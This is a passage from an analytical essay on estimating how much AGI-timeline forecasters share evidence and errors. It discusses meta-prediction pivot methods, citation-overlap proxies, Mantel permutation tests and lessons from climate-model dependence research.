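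In Palley and Soll's first study, people estimated how often each of 72 biased coins would land heads and guessed the average of the other participants' estimates. Everyone saw the same sample of flips for each coin, and some also saw extra flips. Palley and Soll ran further studies on grocery prices and college basketball games. Rilling reanalysed these data along with two other sets, and included a third method, *surprising overshoot*, which Cem Peker published in 2023. That method finds the share of meta-predictions above the average forecast. If the share is 80 per cent, it picks the forecast that 80 per cent of the others exceed.

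The table shows how much each method reduced the typical error compared with a simple average, calculated from Rilling's results.

| Task | Forecasters | Questions | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot | Surprising overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, with different extra flips for each person | 46–125 | 72 | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| Coins, with the same extra flips for a subgroup | 46–125 | 24 | 8% | 8% | 13% |
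| Grocery prices | 49 | 10 | 7% | 13% | 7% |
| Calories in pictured food | 68–107 | 36 | 5% | 9% | 4% |
| Basketball, round of 64 | 48–165 | 96 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The methods worked best on the coins in the first row, where the experimenters had arranged the evidence exactly as the model assumes. In the second row, members of the subgroup all had the same extra evidence, so averaging could not cancel its errors, and none of the three improvements was statistically significant. AGI panels probably include subgroups like this. For example, the METR staff who saw Anthropic's unpublished data share evidence that most forecasters lack.

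The basketball games were the only real forecasts in the table, and the gains there were tiny. A related method, *surprisingly popular*, picks the answer that more people choose than the crowd expected. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* tested it on real predictions. Among the 32 participants who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable, the method did worse than an ordinary vote, but it did better among people who had scored well on a knowledge test.

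Rilling also calculated which multiple of the gap would have worked best. It was 1.5 for the coins in the first row, 5.7 for calories and 7.8 for groceries. In the model, the ideal multiple for a large crowd is 1 divided by the slope, so 7.8 corresponds to a slope of 0.13 and, if everyone had private evidence, an error correlation of 0.87. Either the shoppers' information overlapped a great deal or they didn't reason about one another as the model assumes. We can't tell which from the data, and the grocery figure comes from only ten questions.

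Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, used the same pair of answers to weight forecasts. Someone whose forecast equals their meta-prediction, which is their guess about everyone else's forecasts, probably has no private information to add. The method therefore gives a forecast more weight the further it is from that person's meta-prediction. They tested it on 500 true-or-false statements from American school science. The 459 participants who remained after they excluded 41 people for admitted cheating each judged 100 statements.

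Their method, which also pushed the combined probabilities closer to 0 or 1, scored 6.6 points higher than the simple average on a scale where 100 is perfect. By their figures, the minimal pivot gained 2.4 points over the average, and the partial information method, which uses only the forecasts, gained 1.6. The extra question therefore helped somewhat, but how analysts used the answers mattered more. The methods did not differ significantly on the basketball data, perhaps because that crowd contained no experts.

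### What AI forecasting studies have asked

Researchers who study long-run risks like meta-predictions because nobody has to wait for the outcome. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends *reciprocal scoring*, in which top forecasters try to predict one another's judgements. The XPT asked participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of other participants' answers. Researchers could use these responses to estimate slopes for AI questions, but only the responses from the first stage, before participants debated the questions, would be suitable. No one seems to have published such an estimate.

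One question in LEAP's first wave looks like a meta-prediction. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched the actual state of AI. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant but not transformative. The average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose rapid and 28 per cent to choose slow.

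*Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, first presented these figures as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. A reader pointed out two problems in the comments. Panellists had to choose the closest of three scenarios, so a vote for rapid progress wouldn't mean that everything in that scenario had happened. The question also asked for a share of votes rather than a probability. Someone who is 51 per cent sure that 30 per cent of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99 per cent sure.

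A panellist's average expectation can differ widely from the result she thinks most likely. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, and thinks that 90 per cent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario if it happened and 10 per cent would choose it even if it didn't. On average she expects 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26 per cent of the panel to choose it, but the most likely result is 10 per cent. She could reasonably give either answer, and neither equals her own 20 per cent probability of rapid progress.

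The institute corrected the announcement and the full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. But the correction doesn't fix any mistakes in the panellists' answers, and if the people who ran the survey could confuse a share with a probability, some of the panellists probably did too.

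Palley and Soll's method compares a person's forecast with that person's guess about the forecasts others are making now, from the evidence they have now. LEAP asked what panellists will think in 2030, after they have seen what happened, so even a panellist who read the question perfectly was not giving the kind of meta-prediction the method needs. The wording lets the institute score the answers by counting votes, but the answers contain little information about who shares evidence today. The same is true of LEAP's 2026 question about when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

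LEAP could collect suitable data with two questions in the same wave. One would ask for the chance of AGI by, say, the end of 2035, and the other for the average chance that the rest of the panel will give. Probabilities are better than dates here because a few people who answer 2200 can move an average date by years. This adds one question per forecast, which may explain why few tournaments do it. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) recommends measures based on peers' answers when outcomes are a long way off, but it leaves pivoting out of its comparison because that method needs the extra answer.

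### How well do forecasters reason about each other?

People often assume that others think as they do. In the model, some of this is correct, because Anna's forecast is her best guide to evidence she can't see. If Anna says 2030 and guesses 2031 for the others, while Ben says 2040 and guesses 2039, the slope is 0.8, which implies an error correlation of only 0.2. But if they guessed this way only because they found it hard to imagine disagreement, their errors could be much more correlated.

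Careless answers have the opposite effect. Some people choose an AGI date almost at random from a range they find plausible, but guess the rest of the panel's forecasts separately. If half the variance in the forecasts is such noise, a true slope of 0.4 is measured as 0.2. The estimated error correlation then rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the estimated average private signal moves from 2029 to 2024.

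Forecasters may also misjudge what others on the panel believe. Someone who thinks economists are more sceptical about AI than employees of AI companies are will guess a later average for a panel full of economists. In LEAP's first three waves, however, only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups of experts showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. A gap between forecasts and meta-predictions could therefore come from a mistaken stereotype, but pivoting would treat it as evidence of private information.

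Even the coin experiment's results didn't fully match the model's predictions. Palley and Soll knew which flips each participant had seen, so they could calculate the ideal answers. Both the estimates and the guesses about others were too close to 50 heads in 100, probably because some participants already believed that coins are fair. As a result, the minimal pivot helped less with coins that nearly always landed on the same side. AGI forecasters also have prior expectations, and nobody can calculate their ideal answers.

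### Sharing that nobody notices

Meta-predictions can reveal only the overlap that forecasters know about. Anna may think few others have studied a certain chart of AI companies' revenue, when half the panel has. She will treat the chart as private evidence, and so will everyone else who used it. In the example with an error correlation of 0.6, suppose that half of the error variance in each private signal comes from a chart that everyone used without realising that the others had too. The covariance of two people's errors rises from 8.64 to 11.52, and the true correlation is 0.8. The slope is still 0.4, so an analyst would report a correlation of 0.6.

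Pivoting makes this problem worse. If the unnoticed source makes every private signal five years too early, the average forecast is only two years too early, because private signals have a weight of 0.4. The full correction replaces the average forecast with the average private signal, so the corrected date is five years too early. The minimal pivot gives a date about three years too early.

The slope and the gap, like the spread of the forecasts, can't reveal an error common to shared and private evidence, because they stay the same when every answer is too late by the same number of years. Pivoting can remove an error in the shared signal only if the private signals don't have the same error. For example, it would not have corrected the XPT participants' low forecasts for AI tests if their private evidence was as misleading as the published trends.

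An analyst can find some of the unnoticed overlap by comparing the slope with a table of the sources panellists cite. If a panel's meta-predictions suggest that most of its evidence is private, but nearly everyone cites the same METR report, the panellists have probably underestimated how much they share.

### When everyone can see the crowd

The method needs forecasters to guess what others will say, but many AGI forecasters can look up the answer. If Metaculus shows a date of November 2030 and asks its users for the crowd's average, nearly all will give that date. The slope will then be close to 0, which implies an error correlation of nearly 1 even if every user has excellent private evidence. An analyst who divided the gap by that slope could get almost any corrected date.

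Panellists may know what others are likely to forecast even when the current results are hidden. LEAP publishes its findings, so a panellist who sees a repeated question can start from the average in the last report. Most people who follow the subject also know roughly what the forecasts are on Metaculus and from the best-known forecasters. Meta-predictions should therefore be more informative on a question that a panel has never answered before, such as the date of a newly defined milestone.

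Seeing the crowd's forecasts can also change what people forecast. Da and Huang, in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, tracked what users of Estimize, a website for forecasting company earnings, viewed before making a forecast. The more public information users viewed, the less weight they gave to their own private information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the group's combined forecast became less accurate because it left out useful private information. Da and Huang then ran experiments with the site, restricting what randomly chosen users could see, and confirmed that independent forecasts gave a more accurate consensus. Estimize began hiding the crowd's forecasts in November 2015.

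## How can the proxies be checked and combined?

Each of the five proxies captures a different part of what forecasters share, and each is likely to be wrong in its own way.

| Proxy | What it measures | Data it needs | Likely bias in the estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on resolved AI questions | Past errors | Each person's forecasts on many resolved questions | Too high if one surprise affected most of the questions |
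| Traced citations | Cited evidence | Published reasons, traced to root sources | Usually too low, because conversations leave no citation |
| Joint revisions | Response to new evidence | Each person's dates before and after many releases | Too low for older evidence, too high if people follow the crowd |
| Reported weights | Remembered influence | A questionnaire, and a guess at how wrong each source is | Too high for famous reports, too low for friends |
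| Meta-predictions | Perceived sharing | One extra question per forecast | Too low if people don't notice what they share, too high if they can see the crowd's forecast |

The results also come in different units. The AI Futures Project and Patel had a Jaccard index of 0.29 in November 2026, but that doesn't mean their errors have a correlation of 0.29. Before combining the proxies, an analyst needs to know how well each one predicts shared errors and how to convert it into an error correlation.

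### A test on questions that will soon resolve

Suppose twenty people forecast 40 quantities, such as test scores, revenues and chip sales, that will all be known within a year. Each person answers without seeing the other forecasts, lists the sources behind each answer and divides 100 points among those sources. The analyst calculates the proxies for all 190 pairs of people and publishes them before any question resolves, so nobody can adjust them to fit the outcomes. After the questions resolve, the analyst calculates each pair's error correlation. If citations are a good proxy, pairs with higher Jaccard indices should tend to have higher error correlations.

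The test must be adapted for meta-predictions, because their slope describes a whole panel rather than a pair of forecasters. The analyst could calculate a slope for each of several groups, such as economists and AI researchers, and check whether the groups with lower slopes had more correlated errors.

Some forecasters in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed made the kind of mistake this test should detect. They were forecasting the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing real software faults, which stood at 72 per cent. They forecast about 90 per cent, arguing that scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they are rising steeply, but the result was closer to 80. Any two people who gave this argument had recorded the same reason before the outcome, and their forecasts turned out to share an error. Epoch AI's reviewer still thinks the argument was broadly right and the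 miss may have been chance, so even sound shared reasoning can produce a shared error.

A useful proxy could still produce a weak result if it is tested on few questions. Suppose the true error correlations average 0.3 and vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.15. With only 12 questions, sampling noise adds a standard deviation of about 0.27 to each estimate, so even a perfect proxy would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the measured values. With 40 independent questions, that correlation would rise to 0.72.

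### Why 190 pairs are not 190 observations

Each of the twenty people belongs to 19 pairs. If Anna's forecasts are unusual, all 19 of her error correlations may be low, and an ordinary significance test would treat that one fact as 19 independent observations. Geneticists face the same problem when they compare pairs of people. *Identification of genes associated with complex traits* addresses it with a method that Nathan Mantel developed in the 1960s to study whether cases of a disease cluster in space and time.

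Take four forecasters, who form six pairs.

| Pair | Jaccard index | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Anna and Clara | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Anna and Dan | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Ben and Clara | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Ben and Dan | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Clara and Dan | 0.2 | 0.3 |

*Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) describes the procedure. The analyst first multiplies the two numbers in each row and adds up the results, which gives 0.76 here. The analyst then shuffles the four names on the error correlations, leaves the Jaccard indices alone and recalculates the total. If Ben and Dan swap names, for example, all of Ben's error correlations move to Dan. *Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* (2017) explains that this shuffling keeps the structure of the data and breaks only the link between the two sets of numbers.

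Four names have 24 possible orders, and only the original order gives a total as high as 0.76. The chance of such a close match by luck is therefore 1 in 24, or about 4 per cent. If the analyst had shuffled the six error correlations as if they were separate observations, the chance would have appeared to be 1 in 90. Twenty names have too many orders to try, so the analyst would take several thousand at random and count how often the total is at least as high as the original.

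An extension of the method controls for a third property of each pair, such as accuracy. This matters because two careful forecasters may read the same reports and make similar small errors without the reports causing the errors.

Copying is harder to deal with. *Future Tense and Economic Decisions*, a study of languages and saving habits, describes a dispute over the method's reliability, including a simulation in which it found false links when traits spread between groups. Forecasters who work together may likewise pick up both sources and habits of thought from one another. The analyst can partly allow for this by shuffling names only within groups, such as among superforecasters. Shuffling names also can't make up for a shortage of questions.

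### The closest tests so far

No one seems to have published this test for people who forecast AI. The nearest equivalent, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), measured how often pairs of AI models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Pairs agreed more often if they shared a developer or a basic design, or were similar in size. In three datasets, these and other features, including accuracy, explained between 34 and 62 per cent of the variation in agreement. More accurate models also made more similar errors, which is a good reason to control for accuracy. But the study fitted its equation to errors that had already happened, and a proxy for AGI forecasts has to work before the questions resolve.

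Researchers have checked whether other proxies that don't need outcomes measure skill, but not whether they measure overlap in information. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected over 40 measures of forecasting skill, some of which score people by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports that AI forecasters whose answers are more consistent tend to be more accurate. Neither kind of measure shows who shares evidence, and scoring people by their closeness to the crowd could favour those who have the most in common with everyone else.

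Researchers could run a retrospective test on the XPT's resolved questions. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* notes that the tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, so participants may have written down the reasons most likely to convince others rather than the ones that persuaded them. LEAP could run the test on new questions. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, so some pairs of panelists should share far more evidence than others.

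An experimenter could also try the test on AI forecasters first, choosing which documents each one sees. The experimenter would then know how many documents each pair shared and could check whether the proxies matched that number. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) argues that dividing the evidence among AI forecasters makes their errors less correlated, though they may then find it harder to interpret one another's reasoning. But AI models also share training data that the document counts would miss, and their errors were already highly correlated in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*.

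### What climate scientists have learned

Climate scientists also have to judge, before they know the outcome, how much their forecasts depend on one another. Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues count more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes in the main international comparison project (*Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, 2026). Many of these models share parts. For example, American, Canadian, British and Norwegian models all use the same method to calculate how radiation passes through cloudy air.

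Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by the patterns of temperature or rainfall they produced, and the groups reflected many of the models' known relationships. Models were strongly similar if they came from the same institute, used versions of the same atmosphere component or were successive versions of one model. In a 2013 paper with the same main title, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman found that most of the next generation of models were closely tied to their predecessors, and that some also shared ideas and code with other models. They argued that this makes the combined results harder to interpret but "largely goes unnoticed".

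*Interdependency in Multimodel Climate Projections* (Boé, 2018) used a measure very close to a citation index. It counted how many of four components (atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice) each pair of climate models shared. The more components two models shared, the closer their results were, both for average climate and for future changes, and even one shared component usually had a visible effect. This is encouraging for the Jaccard index, which also counts every source equally. Monerie ran nearly the test proposed here for forecasters, applying Boé's idea to rainfall in West Africa and comparing the models' biases as well as their projections, with random resampling as a baseline.

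However, models can produce similar results without depending on each other. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of 167 climate models and pointed out that two models may agree because they share code or because both are close to the truth. In one experiment they cite, researchers built water models from known parts but couldn't fully reconstruct the ancestry from the models' output. They also cite an estimate that 24 climate models were worth only about eight independent ones, based on how similar their errors were.

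In *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) compare three definitions of dependence: shared ancestry, similar output and correlated errors. They advise researchers to choose a definition that suits their question. Two AGI forecasters, for example, might share all their evidence about software and none about robots. Their dates for the Automated Coder would then overlap much more than their dates for Metaculus's general AI, which also has to do well at robotics.

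They also argue that sharing well-established knowledge is harmless, since all climate models should agree on the basic equations of fluid motion, and that dependence matters only where observations leave room for doubt. An analyst tracing AGI citations could therefore leave out facts that anyone can check, such as a model's release date, and keep contestable claims, such as METR's guess that AI caused 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration.

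Even independent climate models can have correlated errors. Suppose the real climate and each model's simulation vary by chance around the same average, each with a variance of 1. A model's error is the difference between its simulation and reality, so the error has a variance of 2. Half of that variance comes from reality, which is the same for both models, so their errors have a correlation of 1/2. An analyst should compare a measured correlation with a baseline like this rather than with zero. For forecasters, the baseline depends on how much they know. It was 0.57 in the earlier example of two people who shared no information.

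Abramowitz and colleagues' main advice is to use separate data to choose and test any correction for dependence. One method is to choose the weights using one historical period and test them on a different one. Another is to treat one model as reality, choose weights for the other models using its simulated past, and test how well the weighted combination predicts its simulated future.

An analyst could adapt this second method to AGI forecasts today by treating Clara's forecasts as the outcomes, choosing weights for the other forecasters on half of the questions and testing those weights on the rest. The analyst should first remove anyone whose forecasts are closely related to Clara's. If Kokotajlo's forecasts were treated as the outcomes instead, any method that gave Lifland a high weight would look good, because the two use the same model. A method could also pass the test but predict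 the actual outcomes badly if all the forecasters share a mistake.

A correction that works on one quantity may fail on another. In one study that Abramowitz and colleagues describe, choosing climate models by how well they matched average past temperatures also improved predictions of the simulated future, but choosing them by how well they matched past temperature trends did not. Weights based on AI test scores might likewise fail to improve forecasts of AGI dates.

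### Where the comparison with climate fails

Climate models are better documented than forecasters' reasoning. Kuma and colleagues could trace models' ancestry through published descriptions even when the code was private, but no equivalent record exists of the conversations that influenced Patel. Climate models also produce results for thousands of places and months, which scientists can compare with decades of observations. An AGI forecaster may publish only one date and a few dozen shorter-term forecasts.

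Forecasters read one another and change their minds, whereas a finished climate model doesn't change its projection after another model's results come out. Climate models that share code also keep sharing it until someone rewrites it, but the AI Futures Project changed its main source twice in seven months.

Katzenberger and colleagues report that climate models' performance on the past is only weakly related to how much change they project, even though the same physical laws will apply in 2100 as today. The link between AI test scores and AGI dates is probably weaker still. Climate scientists also have no generally accepted definition of model independence after more than a decade of work.

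### From several proxies to one range

*Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, a decision analysis paper, examines how to merge several estimates of a correlation. For AGI forecasts, an analyst could start with a *prior range*, the values that seem plausible before looking at any proxy. Typical error correlations are 0.1 to 0.3 in human crowds, about 0.4 in Cooke's expert panels and 0.6 to 0.8 among professional economists. The analyst might therefore give an 80 per cent chance that the correlation for an AGI panel is between 0.3 and 0.8. With a normal distribution, this corresponds to a central estimate of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

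The analyst next uses the validation test results to convert each proxy into an error correlation. If pairs with no sources in common had an average error correlation of 0.45, and each extra 0.1 on the Jaccard index added 0.05, an AGI panel with an average index of 0.4 would have an estimated correlation of 0.65. The starting value of 0.45 represents everything citations miss, including surprises that affect all forecasters. If the analyst left it out, the estimate could be badly wrong even if the proxy ranked the pairs perfectly.

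The analyst then discounts the estimate according to how inaccurate the proxy was in the test, with an extra allowance because AGI questions are different:

weight on the proxy = prior variance/(prior variance + proxy's error variance)

If the proxy's typical error is 0.25, its weight is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0625) = 0.39, and the central estimate moves from 0.55 to 0.59. If the typical error is 0.5, the estimate moves only to 0.56. A proxy with no predictive value in a large enough test should get no weight.

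Several proxies may miss the same thing. If Anna and Ben have both forgotten a conversation that influenced them, it won't appear in their citations, their reported weights or their meta-predictions. Suppose three proxies each give an estimated correlation of 0.65, with typical errors of 0.25. The average would have a standard error of 0.14 if those errors were independent, but 0.20 if each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5. Combining this average with the prior gives a central estimate of 0.60 and an 80 per cent range of 0.42 to 0.78.

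If twenty forecasters' individual dates are typically off by 6 years, the prior correlation range of 0.3 to 0.8 gives their average date a standard error of 3.5 to 5.4 years. The combined range narrows this only to 4.0 to 5.3 years. However, the 6 years is an assumption. If the analyst knows only that the forecasters' dates have a spread of 4 years, a higher correlation also implies larger individual errors, so narrowing the correlation range has more effect on the standard error.

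| Error correlation | Standard error if the typical error is 6 years | Standard error if the spread is 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.42 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.78 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| 0.8 | 5.4 | 8.0 |

### When the proxies disagree

Suppose Anna and Ben cite nearly all the same sources, but their errors on resolved AI questions are almost unrelated. They may use the sources differently, the questions may have had little to do with those sources, or the sources may have been right. If METR's trend correctly predicted every result, for example, relying on it would have caused no shared errors. The analyst should look separately at questions on which the shared source was wrong. If Anna and Ben missed those in the same direction, their citations are a better guide than their overall error correlation to what would happen if the source were wrong about AGI.

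The reverse conflict, with few shared citations and highly correlated errors, could come from one surprise that affected everybody. To check, the analyst can subtract the panel's average error on each question from Anna's and Ben's errors. If their remaining errors are still correlated, they probably share something that the rest of the panel lacks, such as a method, an uncited source or a habit of copying each other. If the remaining errors are unrelated, the original correlation probably came from something that affected the whole panel, such as a surprise or evidence that everyone used.

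Forecasters' revisions may also contradict what they say about their sources. If Ben gives METR 10 of his 100 points but moves his date by three years when METR corrects a figure, his revision is probably the better guide to how much he relies on METR, provided nothing else that week affected his date.

When checks like these don't settle the matter, averaging the two results would hide their disagreement. Abramowitz and colleagues make a similar point about choosing models to match temperature or rainfall. If the two selections differ greatly, the difference is information about how uncertain the projections are. An analyst who estimates a correlation of 0.7 from citations and 0.3 from resolved questions should publish a range that includes both.

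### Are rough estimates better than none?

The best argument for using rough proxies is that ignoring overlap also requires an assumption. The usual formula for the standard error of twenty forecasts assumes a correlation of 0, which gives 1.3 years in the example. A correlation of 0.3, at the low end of the prior range, makes the standard error nearly three times as large. Ignoring overlap can also lead to poor choices about whom to include. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a study in which choosing climate models only by their individual performance sometimes gave a worse average than choosing them at random.

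The argument against calculating a figure is that it looks like a measurement even when it mostly reflects the analyst's assumptions. In the example, lowering the starting central estimate from 0.55 to 0.3 would change the final range from 0.42–0.78 to 0.29–0.65, with the same evidence from the proxies.

Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson (2026), in *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*, found that a seemingly neutral assumption can have a large effect. They created results for 38 imaginary models and treated every possible set of weights as equally likely. Nearly all the weighted averages then fell close to the simple average, and their spread was only about a sixth as wide as that of the models. Under another assumption that also favoured no model, the spread was about 70 per cent as wide. They warn that weighting models in this way tends to make the uncertainty look smaller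 than it is.

Rough proxies are good enough to reject the assumption that forecasters are independent and to justify a wider range around an average AGI date, but they can't yet set precise weights for individual forecasters because nobody has tested them for that purpose. For climate models, Abramowitz and colleagues advise against untested weights and suggest using one model from each institute. They allow exceptions for near-copies from different institutes and for clearly different models from the same institute.

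An analyst could do the same with AGI forecasters. Suppose three members of one group say 2028, 2029 and 2030, and three unconnected people say 2034, 2036 and 2040. The simple average is about 2033. Counting the group as a single forecast of 2029 moves the average to about 2035. Publishing both dates would show readers how much the average depends on treating the group's members as separate forecasters.
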